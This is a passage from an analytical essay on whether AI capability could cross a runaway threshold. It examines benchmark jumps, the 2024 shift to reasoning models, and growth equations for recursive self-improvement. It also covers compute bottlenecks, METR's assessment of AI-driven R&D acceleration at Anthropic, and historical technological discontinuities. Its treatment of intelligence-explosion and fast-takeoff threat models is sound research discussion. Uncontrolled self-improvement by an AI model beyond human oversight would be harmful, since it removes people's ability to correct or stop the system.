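These two numbers were picked to match the scores, so the agreement shows only that a smooth rise in ability could have produced the scores, not that it did. At about 8 points a year, the rate before April 2024, the same climb would have taken more than 16 months, and fewer people would have found it startling.

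ARC-AGI-3 is harder to explain in this way. The ARC Prize foundation built it as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier system scored 0.50 per cent (ARC Prize's revised figure from April). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July and Astra 62.7 per cent in September.

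Under the formula, each point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Between Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50 per cent, and Opus 5, the odds nearly doubled with each point on Epoch AI's index. Between Opus 5 and Astra, they rose by only about 36 per cent per point. The first rise is the best candidate in the record for a capability threshold on a single benchmark, because general progress could explain it only if it were unusually closely tied to this one test.

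Still, it rests on one score close to zero, where a few lucky moves matter a lot. Developers also had four months to study the published games and may have trained their systems on similar ones. The later slowdown would be unexpected if Opus 5 had just acquired a general ability to solve such games.

### One model with two scores

Astra scored both 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on the same benchmark on the same day. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes information to a model and determines what it can retain from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a Standard harness, which carries forward whatever notes the model keeps, and a Provider Adapter harness. The latter also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compresses long conversations so that the model can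 reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's parameters were the same in every cell of this table. On the Standard harness, results improved steadily with more reasoning, with no sign of a threshold between settings. The run at maximum effort also cost less in total than the one at medium effort, about $26,000 compared with about $48,000, because Astra needed fewer moves when it reasoned longer about each.

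Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the higher score to the harness software. That is half right, since the harness added the last 36 points. But a harness cannot play a game without a model, and nobody has shown that an older model would do nearly as well with the same help. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking its state. A system that works this way loses a lot when it forgets its earlier reasoning.

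A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and its harness. The highest published score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30 to almost 100 per cent in six weeks, but more than half of that rise came from a change in memory that involved no training. Like-for-like comparisons show a smaller rise. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the model scored 70.3 per cent on the Standard harness and 100 per cent on the Provider Adapter, according to results quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

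A perfect score on such a test also doesn't mean that a system has surpassed people in general. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave its successor and five other models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that shared first place on its index.

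### The speed-up of 2024

The 2024 change is the only departure from trend that appears in several composite measures. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the top score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it describes scores from before 2023 as very uncertain.

April may be slightly too early a date for the turning point. The record rose by only 2.4 points between GPT-4 Turbo that month and the eve of o1-mini's release in September. The method fits a single turning point, so a big step in the autumn can make the estimated date too early. The record rose by 12.7 points in the six months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1, compared with about 4 at the old rate. The difference equals roughly a year of progress at the old rate, so this was a small discontinuity as well as a change of slope.

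o1-mini and o1 were among the first reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Typically, the model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares several shapes of curve on four measures of progress, and judges each by how well it predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023, and for those three the best fit was a pair of separate straight lines.

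Two straight lines fit the data better than the other candidates, including a hyperbola, a curve that climbs ever more steeply. Progress that fed on itself strongly enough would tend to follow a hyperbola. The two lines look more like the result of developers switching from one way of improving models to another. In the later data, reasoning models gained 14 points a year and other models gained 6.

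The dates also make feedback an unlikely cause. Popst writes in a comment on the Alignment Forum that the index sped up at least 18 months before AI coding tools, in his judgment, gave researchers much help. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi reports METR's estimate that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, but that estimate dates from the autumn of 2026, and a speedup then cannot explain a change two years earlier.

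Popst suspects that the faster pace is temporary. Developers were scaling up methods that are expensive to extend, but early increases were cheap because they started from very little. This is plausible, and it implies that the slope should fall as spending on reinforcement learning catches up with spending on the rest of training, but the slope had not fallen by September 2026.

### How much size contributed

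GPT-4 is the best evidence that size matters. It scored 126, while the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113. That 13-point gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at the rate of that time. GPT-4 was almost certainly the larger model, but OpenAI has not published what else changed. Progress at the top of the index then stalled. GPT-4 stayed in first place for 50 weeks, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record, and its first successor beat it by a third of a point.

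OpenAI later in effect repeated the experiment with GPT-4.5, which it described in February 2025 as its largest model so far. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, beating the previous record for a model without reasoning training by 1.8 points, but the reasoning model o1 had scored five points more two months earlier. GPT-5 later scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI thinks it probably took less training compute.

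Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison because they share the same underlying network. DeepSeek released V3, a language model, in December 2024. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model made by training the same network further, mainly with reinforcement learning. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7. The new method produced this gain without changing the number of parameters, and the gain was about as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1-mini.

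Epoch AI's data also include families of models that differ mainly in size. Alibaba released six versions of its programming model Qwen2.5-Coder at about the same time.

| Parameters | Index | Gain per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 87.3 | |
| 1.5 billion | 102.4 | 9.5 |
| 3 billion | 107.2 | 4.9 |
| 7 billion | 112.7 | 4.5 |
| 14 billion | 116.1 | 3.3 |
| 32 billion | 119.2 | 2.6 |

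Each doubling helped less than the one before. A threshold would appear in the last column as a doubling that helped much more than its neighbours, but the only large value is at the bottom of the range, where the smallest model's score is very uncertain. Meta's Llama 3.1, which includes larger models, gained about 3.2 points per doubling between 8 and 70 billion parameters and 1.4 between 70 and 405 billion. These families leave gaps between sizes, and the index could hide a jump in a single skill, but the results don't support the idea that general ability starts rising much faster at some number of parameters in this range.

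A high score no longer requires a large number of parameters. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters, scored 145 in April 2026. That is 19 points more than GPT-4, which has an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, about fifty times as many.

### A change of method as the missing piece

If the critical mass argument is about amounts, the speed-up of 2024 counts against it, because a better method applied to the same amount should not trigger a threshold. The largest departure from trend in this period came when developers changed how they trained models, and the period's largest model set no overall record.

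Fermi's successors sustained a chain reaction with far less uranium by replacing graphite with heavy water, and a proponent of the critical mass argument can say that reasoning training did something similar. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed that a new architecture or a missing ability could trigger a sudden jump in capability. On this view, late 2024 was a small example of what they expect. Reasoning training added about a year of progress in six months and almost doubled the pace afterwards, and nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the scores of earlier models.

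Size could also have mattered indirectly. Reinforcement learning can strengthen correct answers only if the model sometimes produces them. A model that solves one problem in a million produces too few for the training to have much effect, but one in ten is plenty. Larger or better-trained models may therefore have made the method worth using. A developer could test this by giving networks of many sizes the same reasoning training and checking whether the benefit appears abruptly. Comparing released models is not an adequate test, because their developers trained them in different ways.

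AI systems may also still lack the ability to improve with practice. *The Epoch Brief* introduces EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether they get better at a task through repeated attempts, and reports that they struggle to learn from experience. This ability is close to continual learning, which many researchers consider the main gap between machines and people. Better memory raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort from 63 to 99 per cent, which gives some idea of how much it can help.

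But this version of the argument lacks much of what made the original alarming. It drops the claim that developers will cross a line simply by building bigger systems, and it makes the timing depend on discoveries that may not come. Its proponents also have to explain why the next discovery would have a far larger effect than the last. Reasoning training was probably the most important new method of these years, and it produced a faster rise on the same index. Proponents who use the gap between chimpanzees and humans as the comparison need an ingredient with a much larger effect than that.

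### How the sceptics' forecasts fared

People who expected slow progress have mostly been wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a strong record in forecasting, concluded in 2026 from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The median expert still does not expect artificial general intelligence until 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The definition is demanding, since a system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The mistakes about benchmarks are a reason to trust this date less, though they do not show that it is wrong.

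Sceptics of a sudden break did better. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, held that Claude Mythos was near the existing trend. Epoch AI's index supports him in the case of Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Adding 14 points a year to GPT-5's score gives 161.7 for June 2026, and Fable 5 scored 162.5.

Staying near the trend is not very reassuring when the trend is this steep. In about 14 months, the best models went from failing almost every Tier 4 problem to solving almost every one, without any jump on the index. People who judged from the individual tests had little time to adjust.

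The record also covers only a small range of training compute, the quantity that matters to the original argument. By published estimates, training compute grew about 25-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. The forecaster who began with a 50 per cent belief in a threshold somewhere in the next ten orders of magnitude should lower it only to 46 per cent, even if she counts everything between those two models as uneventful.

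## The conditions for runaway self-improvement

Frontier systems could improve smoothly for years and still be close to a feedback threshold. That threshold depends on how much each improvement in AI helps AI systems make the next one, which benchmark scores do not measure. Of the three claims in the critical mass argument, this is the one with an exact counterpart in nuclear physics.

### A threshold in the returns

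Many models of self-improvement come down to one equation:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

*A* is the capability of AI, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises. The constant *k* only scales that speed, and is not the multiplication factor of a chain reaction, which is also written *k*. The exponent *r* describes the returns, meaning how much a rise in capability speeds up further improvement. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed of improvement. If *r* is 1.2, doubling capability multiplies the speed by about 2.3, and if *r* is 0.8, by about 1.7.

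The table starts from a capability of 1 and sets *k* to 1.

| Time | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 13 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

The columns hardly differ at first. At *r* = 1 every doubling takes the same time, which is ordinary exponential growth. At 0.8 each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the one before. At 1.2 each takes 13 per cent less time, so infinitely many doublings fit into five units of time, and the curve has a vertical asymptote at that point.

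The threshold is *r* = 1, regardless of how capable the system is. At *r* = 1.2, starting with half the capability only delays the asymptote from time 5 to about 5.7. At *r* = 0.8, a system a thousand times as capable grows at a quarter of the proportional rate. There would be a critical mass in the ordinary sense only if *r* rose as systems improved and passed 1 at some level of capability.

### Where the returns come from

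The Oxford philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, builds *r* up from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and the exponent *β* is above zero because ideas get harder to find. If *λ* is 0.7 and *β* is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.6 times as fast. Doubling the level of technology, with the same number of researchers, makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, so the percentage growth rate falls. If the number of researchers stays fixed, that rate keeps falling indefinitely.

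AI changes this because the AI systems can be the researchers. Let *A* measure how efficiently AI uses computing power, and let *C* be the computing power that a company gives to its AI researchers. The amount of AI labour is then *L* = *CA*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = *δC*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

so *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*. In the example *r* is 1.2, and if *β* were 0.9 instead it would be 0.8. The loop runs away if the benefit of extra researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

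Ord points out that this describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not strictly of intelligence. The machines become cheaper to run, so there are more of them, but none is smarter than before. He treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on their own intelligence. Tadepalli (2026) raises a related problem in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. If quantity can always make up for quality, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

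Other papers use *r* for a different quantity, which in the simplest case is the ratio *λ*/*β*. In the example this ratio is 1.4, while Ord's *r* is 1.2. Both pass 1 at the same point, but figures from papers that define *r* differently should not be compared directly. The ratio is the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles once. If the extra efficiency supplies the next round of researchers, each doubling leads to 1.4 more. The ratio is therefore a multiplication factor, with a doubling in place of a fission. The doubling is the repeating event that Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium lacked, although it averages over many discoveries of unequal size.

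Tadepalli collects estimates of this ratio from past progress in several fields.

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models (Tadepalli's own) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

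All but one of the ranges include 1, so the historical record does not show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

### Fast growth without an asymptote

In the equation with *A*^*r*, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*, growth is faster than any exponential, but capability stays finite at every date. Growth would still be very fast. A system that starts at 2 reaches about 170 after two units of time and 1.1 million after three.

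The more important reason to doubt an asymptote is that feedback takes time. A company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next. Ord calls the time each cycle takes the generation time, a term he borrows partly from nuclear chain reactions. He proves that an asymptote occurs if and only if the generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite and the gains add up without limit. If every generation takes at least a month, only a finite number can happen by any given date, so finite gains per generation cannot produce an asymptote.

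In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case in which computers double in speed in two years, and faster computers let digital researchers achieve the next doubling in one year, the next in six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would then happen within four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take just under four years, but every later one takes a month. Speed then no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, though computers still become about 4,000 times faster each year.

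Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but designing a better way to train one takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI system good, so they would probably run out of improvements quickly. Delayed neutrons slow a reactor for a similar reason. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over from people, settle at a much faster exponential rate, and then level off.

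Self-improvement could be dangerous even if it never ran away. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the progress curve, the world would get a decade of progress each year.

His results also limit what measurements can show. Whether growth has an asymptote depends on the whole future course of the returns, and measurements cover only a small stretch of it. Returns that are now above 1 could later fall below it, or the reverse. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though he counts returns above 1 as some evidence for one. Even growth rates that rise steadily, from 10 per cent a month to 20 and then 30, do not indicate an asymptote.

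Walsh's worry that the shape of growth depends on the scale matters less here than it did for benchmarks. If a quantity passes every limit before some date, its logarithm does too, so switching to a logarithmic scale cannot create or remove an asymptote. Some measures could still go to infinity without much else changing. For example, METR's time horizon would be infinite for a system that never failed at the kinds of task METR sets, even if it were poor at everything else.

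### Whether returns diminish too fast

In Walsh's example of diminishing returns, each gain is half the one before. The example fails Ord's second condition, so the system stays below double its starting level no matter how quickly the rounds of improvement come.

But diminishing gains do not always lead to a ceiling. If the gains are a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the starting level, the third one takes the system past double. Progress then slows, and passing ten times the starting level takes more than 12,000 rounds, but it never stops. If each round took half as long as the last, even these gains would produce unlimited growth in a finite time. Walsh has shown that endless improvement can be harmless, but to show that it will be, he would need evidence about how fast the gains shrink.

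Walsh's distinction between skill at a task and skill at self-improvement was a serious point when no machine did AI research. Companies now train systems to do that research and measure how well they do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Walsh's distinction still applies because these abilities are uneven, and a system can be good at much of AI research while depending on people for the rest.

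Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Good and his successors rely on implausible assumptions about growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, since it need not if ideas get harder to find or the loop hits a bottleneck. Bostrom was more explicit in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where he wrote the speed of improvement as optimisation power (the effort and skill that go into improving a system) divided by recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). If the power comes from the machine and rises in proportion to *A*, while recalcitrance rises as *A*^*q*, then *r* = 1 − *q*. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, and any steady rise in it puts *r* below 1. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely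 on the assumption about recalcitrance, and Thorstad thinks the arguments for assuming it stays low are weak.

Thorstad argues partly that intelligence has grown slowly compared with hardware. Ord's chess example shows how much this depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which people often cite as a sign of diminishing returns, but exponentially in their odds of winning, because every 400 Elo points multiply those odds by ten. Thorstad's stronger argument is that ideas get harder to find. The model already includes that effect as *β*, and the open question is whether extra AI labour outweighs it. His criticism works well against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but less well against the claim that one is possible.

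The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam has made a similar objection from computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. If building a mind of capability *A* takes work proportional to *A*^*p*, and such a mind does *A* units of work per unit of time, then *r* = 2 − *p*. If the work grows as the square of the capability, *r* is 0, and a self-improving machine improves only at a constant rate.

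The essayist Gwern Branwen answers in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such results usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, while a designer can accept an approximate answer, change the problem or use more hardware. This is a good reply, because nobody knows *p* for the design of minds and complexity theory does not supply it. Branwen also argues that a small advantage in intelligence may matter a great deal in competition. That argument concerns the effects of intelligence, so it supports an impact threshold but does not help to show that improvement would sustain itself.

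### Bottlenecks in computing power

An automated researcher still needs computers for its experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily AI companies can substitute thinking for computing power. When *σ* is high, researchers who are short of computers can make up for it by choosing their experiments better. When *σ* is close to zero, research needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, so a hundred times as many researchers with twice as many computers would make only about twice as much progress.

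Whitfill and Wu get opposite answers from two models. In the first, thinking and computing power are strong substitutes, so an explosion could go ahead without more chips. The second accounts for the growing size of experiments on frontier systems, and in it *σ* is about zero, which means that extra thinking can't make up for a lack of computing power. Neither answer is secure, because they had little data, especially on what companies spend on research computing. Which model is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small AI systems or must test their ideas at full size.

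Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence for the second view. In 2024, OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. By one estimate, new methods improved efficiency 2.5-fold a year in the largest models but only 1.5-fold in small ones. If new methods help mainly at large scale, progress in methods might slow once computing power stopped growing. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods.

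A bottleneck can also cut an acceleration short. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost by slightly less than half, and further improvements to it save very little. Cunningham and colleagues consider such "growth spurts" likely, because AI will probably help most with work that is easy to check, such as making existing code run faster.

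Income from AI could pay for more chips and relieve the shortage. This second feedback loop is slower because it requires building factories and power stations.

### Estimates of the strength of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for runaway growth in terms a company could measure. They assume that doubling research effort doubles algorithmic efficiency, since both have roughly tripled each year. Based on the historical relation between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to continue, those 4.5 points must be enough to double research effort again, which requires an increase of roughly 15 per cent per point.

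Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9 per cent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was not clear that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast, with models about 16 points higher on the index. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9 per cent a point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overstated their speedup. They conclude that feedback is "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but has been getting stronger.

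That conclusion is sensitive to the first assumption, that efficiency improves threefold each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold. With the same growth in research effort, that estimate lowers the mark to about 7 per cent, which would put their 9 per cent above it. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the mark goes back up.

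Tadepalli is similarly uncertain, but he uses a different method. In his model, runaway self-improvement requires AI to improve in two ways at once. It must take over more of the tasks in AI research, or people become the bottleneck, and it must need less computing power to run, or a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks. He measures the first with METR's time horizons. On his assumptions about how research splits into long and short tasks, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. AI seems to be taking over tasks fast enough, with a central estimate of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. His estimate for the second condition is the 1.07 in the table above. When he varies all the inputs over plausible ranges, both conditions hold in 49 per cent of cases. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion,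 because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence and the model leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments.

Anthropic has published an index of how much of its research is done by AI. Its staff divided the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the time people spend on it. In September 2026 the company reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from under 1 per cent in February. It released only totals, and its own models made the ratings. The share also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did that 26 per cent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast.

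In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the point of making two years of progress in one year. METR, which had unusual access to the company's data, was less sure. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

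METR's own findings came out the same day, 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by Anthropic's version of the Epoch index (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and its wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true speed-up.

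The scores of released models on Epoch AI's index show no such change. The difference is probably due to three models in METR's series, finished between July and October 2026, that Anthropic has not released. The finding therefore depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

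Self-reports from staff are even harder to use. People at Anthropic with access to its best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, that doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' 15 per cent mark if the newer model scored no more than about five points higher. OpenAI got more revealing answers by asking its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount. If the other 60 per cent with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far less than 12. The companies and the questions differ, but the gap suggests that people overestimate their gains when they aren't asked what they would give up to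 keep them.

*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) made the sceptical case about six weeks before METR's report. Naam read the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures for its agents rose steeply, though the tasks may differ from those Naam considered. METR's findings count more directly against him because they come from outside the company and concern the speed of progress itself.

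But if the speed stays at 1.9 times the old rate, progress on the index is a steeper straight line, not a runaway. A feedback threshold requires the speed to keep rising even when the number of people and chips does not, and Anthropic's computing power was still growing. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks, but a shortage of chips would be hard to detect at a company that keeps adding them.

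Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges that Anthropic has already crossed its own twofold threshold, and calculates that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. She acknowledges that this is a naive extrapolation, and one measured speed-up cannot show whether the acceleration will compound. The *Technical primer* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is more cautious, noting that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

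### One system or many

In the growth equation, *A* could describe a single program, everything inside one company or the whole field of AI. Good assumed the first when he wrote about one ultraintelligent machine. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this question on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one project could go from below human ability to far above it before anyone else caught up, because its machine would use each improvement to improve itself further. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements that firms copy, sell and combine. He thought growth might become very fast, as it did after the rise of farming and industry, but would spread across the economy.

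A recent defence of Yudkowsky's side, *Foom & Doom 1*, predicts a "sharp localized takeoff" from a new kind of AI that needs far less computing power. It argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet, and cites the human brain as proof that such a core can exist. The brain proves that a mind can run on 20 watts, but it is weaker evidence that the principle behind it is simple, or that only one group would find it.

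The evidence since 2023 mostly supports Hanson. Reasoning training, which produced the largest departure from trend, spread quickly. DeepSeek's R1 passed o1-mini's score on the Epoch index four months after o1-mini came out. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by two points, or about seven weeks of progress, and in the autumn two models tied for first place. OpenAI also reports that its agents are taking over more research, so the speed-up is probably not confined to Anthropic.

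Those comparisons cover only what companies have released, so they could miss progress that a company keeps secret. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details might show other developers how to go faster. He evidently thinks, as Hanson would expect, that rivals could copy the methods if they knew them. He also evidently thinks that Anthropic can delay this by keeping the methods secret. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. If the leader doubled its speed and its rivals kept to the old one, a lead of two points on the index would grow to 16 within a year, and outsiders would see little of that growth until the leader released its models.

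## Whether the effects of a new technology arrive suddenly

Even if an AI company's systems began to improve themselves very quickly, the rest of the world might change slowly, because people have to find uses for a technology, pay for it and allow it. Systems that improve steadily could also have sudden effects when they cross an impact threshold. Earlier technologies provide some evidence of how often abrupt changes happen.

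### How often earlier technologies jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its researchers extended until 2020, covers 38 historical trends, such as the length of bridges, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the strength of chess programs. The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a trend stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

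A study of 38 trends found 88 jumps equivalent to ten or more years of progress. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, a German gun that shelled Paris in the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a material that superconducts at an unusually high temperature. Twelve of the trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one large, robust jump.

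That percentage is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for jumps. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, searched the web for pictures of abrupt graphs, and offered rewards, which Discover put at $50 to $500 for a strong example. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the sample as probably "heavily skewed" towards large jumps, so AI Impacts treats the figure as a loose upper bound.

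*A prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a less selective sample of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 of them had made a big jump and guessed that about four would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. That would be 8 per cent instead of 32. But the author relied mostly on quick readings of Wikipedia articles and then raised the estimate for AI to about 30 per cent without a systematic method.

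Measuring jumps in years also makes a fast-moving field look smooth. At 14 points a year, even a ten-year jump on the Epoch Capabilities Index would take 140 points, seven times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. One commenter on the LessWrong post imagines a secret American project that has spent a trillion dollars on AI while others spent $100 million. The commenter calculates that it would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to count as a jump. AI Impacts found no jump in chess programs, or in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known contest in 2012, but its measure could miss startlingly fast changes in AI.

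A technology can also far exceed the previous record without having much effect on the world. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in the number of Americans who died of syphilis, partly because deaths were already falling. The printing press most clearly affected the growth rate of book production, whose doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

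Grace also found that features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged two large jumps per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.3. A score on one benchmark is arguably more like the size of a ship than the ship's value to passengers. Sudden gains on benchmarks may therefore be common even if sudden gains in usefulness are rare.

Jumps often came with a lasting change in growth rate. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace warns that this was a quick observation, but the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 fits it well, since the top score jumped and then kept rising faster than before.

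### Why explosives improved so abruptly in 1945

Over roughly a thousand years, explosives went from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, a jump that AI Impacts equates to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. This may seem to support the critical mass argument, because a nuclear bomb needs a critical mass to explode.

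AI Impacts argues that critical mass explains only a tiny part of the jump. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear explosion. Even if they had started with weak nuclear bombs and improved them gradually over that period, each year would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The main cause was that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with no energy source in between. Grace adds that the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, and that by the time people understood such weapons were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale.

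The atomic bomb used a new source of energy, so someone who cites it as a precedent for AI would need to identify a counterpart, such as a training method far better than any before it. Whether the bomb counts as a sudden advance also depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, although its evidence on costs was weak.

### How gradual gains crossed the Atlantic all at once

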